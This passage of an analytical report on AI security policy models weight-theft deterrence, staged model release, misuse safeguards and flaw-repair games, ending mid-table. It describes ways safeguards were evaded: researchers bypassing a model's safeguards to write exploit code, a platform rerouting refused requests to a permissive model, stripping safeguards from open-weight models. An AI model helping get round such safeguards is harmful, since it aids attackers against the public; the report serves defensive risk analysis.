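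Hiding strong security reduces the expected loss from 95.6 to 50.9, provided that attackers who fail to steal the weights then give up. If attackers think security is weak, 89.3% of them attempt the theft, and only 5% of those succeed. The PRA analyst's fixed attack rates are correct in this case. If attackers distil the model after failing to steal it, the expected loss rises to about 136, which is worse than if the laboratory had disclosed its security from the start.

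### Threats of retaliation

A laboratory can't do much to punish a foreign intelligence service, but its government can impose sanctions, expel diplomats or strike back at the attacker's own systems. A threat of this kind reduces the value of theft to

qV − 10 − rK

where r is the attacker's probability that retaliation will follow an attempt, and K is what it would cost him. Under medium security, rK has to exceed 7 to put off every thief in the example. A punishment that costs him 40 would do if he thought it at least 18% likely. The extra benefit of strong security would then disappear, and the defender should pay no more than 50 for it. Deterrence and protection are partly substitutes for each other.

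The probability r covers several steps. Someone has to notice the theft, trace it to the right state and decide to act on it, and the attacker has to expect all this in advance. At Fireworks, about a month passed between the discovery of the first breach and the announcement that it had affected customers' models. The required punishment also grows with the value of the weights. For a state that values them at 3,000, rK must exceed 142. In this example the deterred thieves all turn to distillation, so the defender still loses 95.6 unless the threat of punishment also covers distillation.

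*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them dominance. It compares this to nuclear deterrence and argues that states are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A data centre that no state could get into would weaken this kind of deterrence. The paper recommends information security mainly to keep weights away from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. SL3 should stop well-resourced terrorists, but stopping a pariah state with a capable intelligence service could require SL4.

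## When, and to whom, should a model be released?

Unlike the theft of model weights, a release is the developer's choice, and most of the people who receive the model are honest. The developer has to decide who gets it and when. The table shows the main options, from most closed to most open. In this debate, "defenders" are the people who maintain software and protect networks.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can she take it back? | What she learns about attackers |
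|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | Her own staff | There is nothing to take back | Nothing |
| Early access for defenders | Organisations she has chosen | Yes, unless it leaks | Little |
| Guarded public access | Anyone, within the limits of the safeguards | Yes, but not the answers users already have | What they try, if she can recognise it |
| Publish the weights | Anyone, with or without safeguards | No | Almost nothing |

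### The value of waiting

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can't undo an open release, but can still open a closed model later. Waiting can therefore be better even when publishing looks worthwhile today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights instead of only hosting it would benefit honest users by 20 units a year for five years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that attackers would use the weights to do 50 units of harm a year, and that otherwise they would do none. Publishing now has an expected value of 100 − 0.3 × 250 = 25, which is better than never publishing. But if the developer hosts the model for a year and learns whether attackers would do this harm, she can publish only if they would not. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 80 = 56, since four years of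 benefit remain.

If she could withdraw the weights after a year, publishing at once would be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (20 − 50) = 61, and she would have no reason to wait. The risk is the same in both calculations, so waiting is better only because publishing the weights is irreversible.

Waiting also helps only if she learns something from it. If she knows no more after a year than before, she publishes anyway for an expected value of 20, which is 5 less than if she had published immediately. If the evidence points to the right case with probability r, waiting is worth 92r − 36, which exceeds the 25 from publishing immediately once r is above about 66%.

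Hosting the model provides some of this evidence, because the developer can see what people try to do with it. Tse and colleagues note that after she publishes the model, she can no longer trace how people use it or link abuse to its source. But the evidence from hosting can also mislead her, because an attacker who expects her to publish next year has a good reason not to misuse the model until then.

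### A race between patches and exploits

Giving defenders early access to a model uses the delay before its public release to reduce harm. The software industry has a similar custom, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and usually waits 90 days before making it public, so that the maker can repair it first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is eroding this head start. Attackers can now find the same flaw themselves, and they can turn a published patch into an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) in hours instead of days or weeks. Giving a new model to defenders first could restore the head start, and they model how long it should last.

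The release decision is modeled as a Stackelberg game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and either withholds the new AI model from both sides or gives only the defender access for the first 0 to 48 weeks. The defender and attacker then race over one to three flaws. Each week, each side takes one step on one flaw, and the step succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has.

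The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of users then install the patch each week, so all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once a patch is out, he can also find the flaw by working backwards from it. He can use a working exploit every week until the game ends, and each week it does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users without the patch.

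The race is zero-sum, so the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and attacking costs him nothing. Both sides can see how far the other has got. Landolt and colleagues solve the race by starting from the last week and working backwards, and the developer picks the window W that maximises

(the defender's result with window W) − 0.05 × W

where 0.05 is the cost of holding the model back for one week. The defender's result is negative, since it consists of the damage plus a small cost for each step the defender takes.

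Nobody has measured weekly success rates for these steps, so Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate them while playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It based the estimates on benchmark results and the developers' own documentation. The table gives the average estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

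| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability 0.31 each week takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, weeks. Adding up the average times of the steps for a single flaw shows why the order of access matters.

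| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. When only the defender has it, the patch comes out first. In the full game, too, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as the model shared by both sides improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the defender's result hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22.

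For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window before public release is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it improves the defender's result by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the delay penalty of 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total, leaves a net gain of about 2.3.

To test this conclusion, Landolt and colleagues randomly drew success rates 150 times for each of four steps between successive models, using the spread of the simulated experts' answers. These runs had only one flaw.

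| New model (previous model) | Draws in which early access was best | Median window | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The percentages are less reassuring than they look. They account for disagreement among five copies of one language model, but Murray and colleagues found simulated experts more certain than human ones. They also leave out uncertainty about the cost of delay, for which there is no public data. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05, chosen from the range in which the answer is neither immediate release nor the longest possible window. They report that early access stayed best at every cost they examined, with shorter windows at higher costs, but warn that the result supports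 a strategy rather than a precise number of weeks.

### What a model of the attacker would add

The random draws vary what each side can do, which is part of what an ARA simulation does, but they never vary what the attacker wants. Landolt and colleagues defend the zero-sum attacker as an upper bound on harm, since a real attacker who had to spend resources on attacks would attack less. But an upper bound on harm also affects the choice of window, because the more damage early access can prevent, the more delay it justifies.

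A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how other assumptions would change the window. If defenders and attackers get a new model on the same day, attacks do 100 units of harm. Every eight weeks that defenders have it to themselves halves the harm still to come, and each week of delay costs 1. The total cost of a window of W weeks is

100 × 0.5^(W/8) + W

which is lowest at 25 weeks, where it is about 36.5. The table shows the best window when one assumption changes at a time.

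| Assumption about attackers | Best window |
|---|---|
| They want maximum damage and attacks are free | 25 weeks |
| Attacks cost them something | 19 weeks |
| They do half as much damage | 17 weeks |
| They pick victims who patch half as fast | 34 weeks |
| There is a 50% chance of an undetected leak on the first day | 17 weeks |
| An equally capable open-weight model appears in week 10 | 10 weeks |

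In the second row, an attack costs the attacker 10 and would bring him 50 if nobody had patched anything. His gain shrinks as defenders patch, and by week 19 it no longer covers his costs, so he gives up and further delay achieves nothing. Attack costs can also lengthen the window. If each week of delay cost 4 instead of 1, the developer should wait only 9 weeks against an attacker who never gives up, but until week 19 against one who gives up then.

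Attackers who don't want maximum damage can make the appropriate window shorter or longer. A spy who reads a company's mail and wants to stay hidden may do less harm than a saboteur, so a shorter window is enough. A criminal who wants easy money may choose hospitals or small councils that take months to install a patch. The harm then falls more slowly, so a longer window is worthwhile unless the remaining harm takes more than 69 weeks to halve. In that case, a week of delay would cost more than the harm it prevents, and the developer should release the model at once.

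The risk of a leak justifies planning a shorter window only if the leak might go unnoticed. A developer who detects a leak can give every defender the model immediately, so the possibility of a detected leak doesn't change how long she should plan to wait. If she doesn't detect it, she keeps waiting to preserve a head start that no longer exists. It also matters who gets the model, since a leak to hobbyists may do little harm.

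Extending defenders' early access beyond week 10 would be pointless, because attackers can then get the same capability from the open-weight model in the last row. Ten weeks of early access still reduce the total cost from 100 to 52. Withholding the model from everyone until week 10 would raise the total cost from 100 to 110, because defenders would have no head start and the developer would bear the cost of the delay.

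In an ARA simulation, attackers could differ in all these respects at once, and the developer would choose the window with the lowest average loss. The developer in *The Oracle's Gambit* commits to a window at the start, but a developer using ARA could instead announce conditions for ending early access, since leaks and rival releases are often visible when they happen. Without a fixed date, though, software makers would be under less pressure to finish their patches, and creating that pressure is one purpose of the 90-day custom.

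### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software. At the launch, Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

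Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The slow repairs are consistent with a result from *The Oracle's Gambit*, in which the success rates for writing and testing patches affected the defender's outcome more than any other rates. But the paper models a race over three flaws, which can't represent a queue of thousands. In that model, going from one flaw to two doubled the best window from 12 weeks to 24.

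Early access also leaked, reportedly on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to the model. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information in an earlier leak. According to the report, they had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. A security executive quoted in the article thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His further claim that China must already have the model is a guess.

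In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. With more partners, more software gets attention, but there are also more places where the model can leak. If each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A developer might therefore start with the organisations whose software protects the most people and add others as long as it can still vet them properly.

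### Two versions of one model

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model in the two versions described earlier, the guarded Fable 5 for the public and the restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations that use the latest restricted version must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

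*The Oracle's Gambit* does not include the option of a guarded version, because its attacker has either the old model or the new one. A guarded version can give the public most of the benefits at once while the window for the dangerous abilities stays open, which makes delay less harmful. In the invented model, if the loss from a week of delay is 0.5 instead of 1, the best window grows from 25 weeks to 33. The argument assumes that the safeguards hold and that the verification programme admits most of the defenders who need the full model.

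A developer can take back a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on both versions on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it shut off access for everyone. Public access returned on 1 July. If the weights had been public, such an order would have come too late for Anthropic to withdraw them.

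The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, and a forecast of what they would do with and without Fable would have shown little reason to withdraw it. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and tests of one bypass don't show what a better one might have let attackers do.

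### When the government goes first

Ten days before the export controls, the president signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to identify these models. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement.

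The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that this is voluntary in practice. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that officials had begun deciding which companies get early access. It quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases.

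In the invented model, giving the government a month of exclusive access is useful if government systems are a large part of what attackers would hit, or if its experts find dangers that the developer missed. Otherwise, hospitals, banks and software makers lose four weeks in which they could have been patching. Outsiders can't check which is true. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models the framework covers is unclear. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two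 pieces are not independent criticism.

The choice of partners affects competition as well as security. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. So some of the people who would have to patch the most widely used software may know the least about when they will get the tools.

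### Publishing the weights

Part of the case for open release is that it helps defenders. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, without depending on a few providers. Open release also reaches defenders who would never be included in a list of 200 partners, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software. It lets outside researchers check the developer's claims, and some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. Open weights also spread the power to use and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries, and they make it easier to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

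The framework in which these arguments appear dates from November 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models and so has a stake in the answer. The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately stripped of safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
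- In the yellow zone, she releases the model in stages or to vetted users.
- In the red zone, she suspends the release.

To place a model, she considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under the framework, she judges capability by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights with further training, because he can often remove safety training with a small number of examples. She should therefore treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability if she plans to publish it. The framework also distinguishes four levels of attacker, a coarser scheme than Zhang's, and covers how they interact. A forecast that treats each attacker separately would miss that a professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download.

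The worst-case test estimates what an attack could achieve, but not how likely anyone is to try one. The framework leaves the final placement to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could agree on all the evidence and still put the same model in different zones.

The framework is closest to ARA in its use of marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A model that only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere adds little. But each developer can argue that its model adds little to the previous release. Ten releases that each raise the harm by 5% raise it by 63% altogether, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

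The same comparison with existing tools supports the view that withholding models achieves little. In June 2026 Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on securing their systems. He cites Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that did about as well on structured cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of a month or two earlier. He also cites a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models that were no longer the most advanced. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

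This evidence is strong for routine hacking and weaker for the abilities that made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview. Uren acknowledges that Kimi 2.5 was worse than the closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. These models mainly helped experts work faster. A developer who withholds a more capable model can therefore still delay the most serious attacks, which is useful if defenders have the model in the meantime.

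A developer's head start might last ten weeks or fifty, depending on how quickly others catch up, and she may be able to forecast that. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that the cyber abilities of the newest models followed a trend visible for nearly two years. He also warned that rivals can distil a closed model and publish the copy, which passes on its abilities without its safeguards. A developer who ignores distillation may therefore overestimate her head start. Meserole recommends giving defenders advanced capabilities first, though he heads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which run such programmes.

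A developer who favours openness can still begin with early access. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and wider hosted access came next. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, and it could have stopped the release at any point before publishing them.

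## Which safeguards against misuse are worth their cost?

A developer who hosts a model instead of publishing its weights can choose its safeguards and change them later. Stricter safeguards stop more misuse but also hinder a larger number of honest users, so she needs to know how much harm each one prevents. SaferAI's risk models leave safeguards out, so she can't use them to estimate the harm prevented. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate it from tests of the safeguards.

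### From red-team results to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards, and she wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit. She considers only attackers who are novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

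The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets the guarded model to fulfil, and how long it takes. A separate team measures how long someone needs to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the tester would have lost an account. The testers should be more skilled than novices and have at least as much money and information. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

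The developer then feeds these times into an "uplift model". Let n be the expected number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) the probability density of the time t that an attacker is willing to spend. The risk without the model, the risk with the guarded model, and the uplift U are

R_none = n × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = n × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

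U = R_post − R_none

where p_none(t) and p_post(t) are the probabilities that an attempt of length t succeeds in each case. (The paper's printed formula for R_none contains the curve for the unguarded model instead, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

Experts estimate p_none(t), and p_pre(t), the curve for the unguarded model, with the help of capability tests. The red team's results turn p_pre into p_post. If an attacker makes Q requests per day, and E(r) is the time he needs to get r requests past the safeguards, then

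p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who makes two requests per day needs 20 days to make 40 requests to an unguarded model. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 10 days, his chance of success after 30 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without them. E(r) is uncertain because some testers are faster than others.

The model makes six assumptions:

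1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model, and just spend more time getting past the safeguards.
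6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. They call the approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. They also say that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

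The inputs are hard to get. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. But every plan made with the model's help contained a critical failure, and Anthropic says it is hard to infer from such tests how much a model would help someone over a project lasting months, which is what the curves p_none(t) and p_pre(t) describe.

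The developer keeps testing after launch, because more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, she has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit. But the simulation assumes that the failure doesn't change the rate of attempts. If news of it attracted more attackers, the developer would have less time.

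### An attacker with another tool

The uplift model does let an attacker react to safeguards in one way, by giving up when his project takes too long, and f(t) determines how often that happens. But he can't switch to another tool, because the model fixes the number of attempts and the requests he makes.

In an invented example, the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days. An attacker succeeds by persisting until the project is finished, so the integral in the formulas equals the share of attackers who persist that long, e^(−days/50).

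| Tool | Days needed | Share who persist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.135 |
| Guarded model | 90 | 0.165 |
| Open-weight model | 75 | 0.223 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 0.301 |

If an attacker can't get the open-weight model, the unguarded model adds 0.301 − 0.135 = 0.166 to the probability that an attempt succeeds and the guarded one adds 0.030, so the safeguards reduce that probability by 0.136. If he can get the open-weight model, he will use it instead of spending 90 days with the guarded one. His probability of success is then 0.223 whether or not the guarded model exists, so the guarded model adds no risk and the safeguards reduce the probability by only 0.301 − 0.223 = 0.078. They delay him by 30 days, but a delay of more than 15 days gives no further reduction.

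The formula can mislead even if there is no open-weight model. If the safeguards lengthened the project to 120 days, the share who persist would be 0.091, and the formula would give a negative uplift, which would mean that offering the model made the world safer. But the attacker would stop using the model and finish in 100 days without it.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success does 100 units of damage. A light safeguard adds 15 days to each attempt and does 20 units of harm to honest users a year, while a strict one adds 30 days and does 60 units of harm. If attackers can't switch, the strict safeguard prevents 136 units of damage and the light one prevents 78. After subtracting the harm to honest users, the strict safeguard has the larger net benefit, 76 units compared with 58. If all attackers can switch, both safeguards prevent 78 units, and the strict one's net benefit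 falls to 18. A defender using ARA would estimate the share of attackers who would switch and should choose the strict safeguard only if that share is below about 31%.

Attackers may be able to switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or motivation to do this, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Novices may not need the skill, because an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already trained versions of many open-weight models for harmful tasks or stripped them of safeguards. The update also describes the methods for preventing this as immature, though removing harmful topics from the training data looks more promising than other approaches.

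One developer's safeguards are therefore worth more when others have them too. If the open-weight model also took 90 days, the strict safeguard would again prevent 136 units instead of 78. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, the guarded model poses no marginal risk, but an industry of such models would still raise the probability of success from 0.135 to 0.165.

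### The cost to honest users

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers (smaller models that screen requests) blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the alternative was to withhold the model from users in every other field. Anthropic let all users of the later Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws. It also chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests.

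Because few users are attackers, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful questions and 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 10,500 harmless questions for each harmful one, so it is worth having if stopping one harmful answer outweighs 10,500 false alarms. If half of the blocked attackers get an equally good answer elsewhere, that threshold rises to about 21,000. The classifier could easily meet it when blocking help with a pandemic weapon, but probably not when blocking help with a phishing email, which many other models can write.

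A developer can lower the cost of false alarms by sending flagged questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable, or by exempting vetted users. According to its February risk report, Anthropic had exempted a few hundred users from its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons, plus government staff with security clearances and up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. In the example, if exemptions cut the cost of the strict safeguard from 60 to 35 and leave the light one at 20, the strict one is the better choice as long as fewer than about 74% of attackers would switch. Without exemptions, that limit is 31%.

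Attackers could also exploit exemptions by passing the checks themselves or stealing an exempt user's credentials. Anthropic considers this unlikely, and in November 2025 it began granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Every safeguard has flaws, and a developer can spend money on finding them before attackers do or on repairing them quickly once attackers have found them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study both kinds of spending in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

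They first ask when repeated testing would eventually remove every flaw. Suppose that there are N flaws, that in each round testers have a probability of at least ε of finding any flaw that remains, that every repair works, and that no later update undoes it. The probability that any flaw is left after t rounds is then at most

N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 flaws and ε = 0.05, about 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain. But the assumption about updates is a strong one, because further training can weaken a model's earlier protections. If new features keep adding possible attacks without limit, testers may eventually fix each flaw but never have all of them fixed at once.

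A developer therefore has to decide how much testing and repair to pay for. In the paper's Stackelberg game, she chooses the rate m at which her testers find a flaw and the rate μ at which she repairs it if the attacker finds it first. The attacker sees both and chooses an effort x, which costs him c per unit and lets him find the flaw at rate rx. He gains v for each unit of time until the repair. His probability of winning the race is rx/(rx + m), and a win lasts 1/μ on average, so his expected utility is

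EU_A(x) = (v/μ) × rx/(rx + m) − cx

The first small amount of effort brings him vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Further effort brings less and less, so he stays away altogether if

m × μ ≥ vr/c

This is the deterrence condition, and θ stands for the right-hand side. The developer can meet it with better testing, faster repair or both. If a unit of m costs her κ and a unit of μ costs η, the cheapest rates that meet it are

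m = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η)

as long as neither is below the rate she already has. If one is, she keeps the rate she has and raises only the other. With current rates m₀ and μ₀, the additional cost of the cheapest rates is 2√(κηθ) − κm₀ − ημ₀.

In the paper's example, v is 4, the defender loses 8 per unit of time, and r, c and both current rates are 1. The deterrence threshold θ is therefore 4, while m × μ is only 1. The attacker wins half the time, and the expected loss is 4. The table compares three plans when discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2.

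| Plan | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current rates | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Invest but put up with some attacks | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Deter the attacker | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

Going from the second plan to full deterrence would cost another 2.03 and save only 1.63. If discovery cost 3 and repair 6, deterrence would cost 7.97 to prevent a loss of 4, and the developer should buy nothing. With these figures for the attacker and the loss, deterrence is the best plan only if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25.

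If the developer invests in both testing and repair, and attacks continue, a fall in the price of repair leads her to buy faster repair and less testing. Successful attacks become shorter but happen as often as before, so she would miss the improvement if she judged her safeguards by counting incidents.

Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of both rates. The company runs a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new method that reliably defeats its classifiers, and more than 100 people take part each month. It had not learned of any such method being public since May 2025, but the ones testers reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. Repair may therefore have been the weaker side, though outsiders can't see what either costs. The reward also has to keep up with what an attacker would pay. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers should buy such methods on black markets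 themselves when the price is low enough for a novice to afford.

### When the attacker's costs are uncertain

The game assumes that the developer knows c, the attacker's cost of effort. Majumdar and Chavan vary this cost in an experiment, with the developer's costs set at 0.6 per unit of discovery and 1.2 per unit of repair. When the attacker's cost is only 0.125, the developer should invest no further in discovery but should more than double the speed of repair. At 0.6, the developer should deter the attacker, and at 4 or above, the developer's existing capabilities are already enough to do so. Majumdar and Chavan leave the case of a developer who is uncertain about such figures to future work.

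ARA can extend the game in this direction. Suppose effort costs the attacker either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the other figures match the experiment. The threshold θ is then 8 for the low-cost attacker and 2 for the high-cost one. A developer who plans for the average cost, 1.25, aims for m × μ = 3.2 and expects no attacks.

| Plan | m | μ | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
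| Deter the average attacker | 2.53 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.40 |
| Deter both types | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Deter only the type with high costs | 1.22 | 1.63 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 2.12 |

The last plan is the best available. The developer gives up on deterring the attacker whose costs are low, and instead pays for faster repair to limit what he gains. She spends less than she would under the plan for the average attacker, and her total cost is lower.

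Like the uplift model, the game leaves out the attacker's other tools, since it assumes that he gets nothing if he makes no effort. If he could use an open-weight model instead, a smaller investment in safeguards would be enough to drive him away, but it would also prevent less harm.

### Which attackers do these models fit?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

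Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. How the accounts used the model was more informative. The 54 accounts, out of 832, that used it to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. A defender who defines attacker types by skill alone, as the uplift model does with its novices, could therefore miss the differences that matter most.

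These accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, because Guru and colleagues chose ones for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify what they did. They exclude people who left after the first refusal or whom nobody noticed. The scores measure how worrying an account's activity is, not whether an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which Anthropic chose because they were notable rather than typical. Several of them contradict the assumptions of the uplift model. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, and the scientists may not have noticed the substitution. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within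 days.

In another case, a researcher planning risky work on bird flu spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the models provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards seem to have reduced the uplift without stopping the research, much as the attacker in the example needs 75 days instead of 60. However, Anthropic is judging its own safeguards and doesn't know which other models the researcher used.

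The people in the biology cases were working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. In two cases involving toxins, its classifier let most of the work through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such advanced work, and that developers should offer these abilities only to users they have vetted.

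The discovery-and-repair game fits an attacker whose gains end when he loses access. A company that distils a model, for example, needs a continuing supply of its answers. The game fits less well when the attacker keeps what he has made. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform ran on local models and kept working.

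| Attacker | Uplift model | Discovery-and-repair game |
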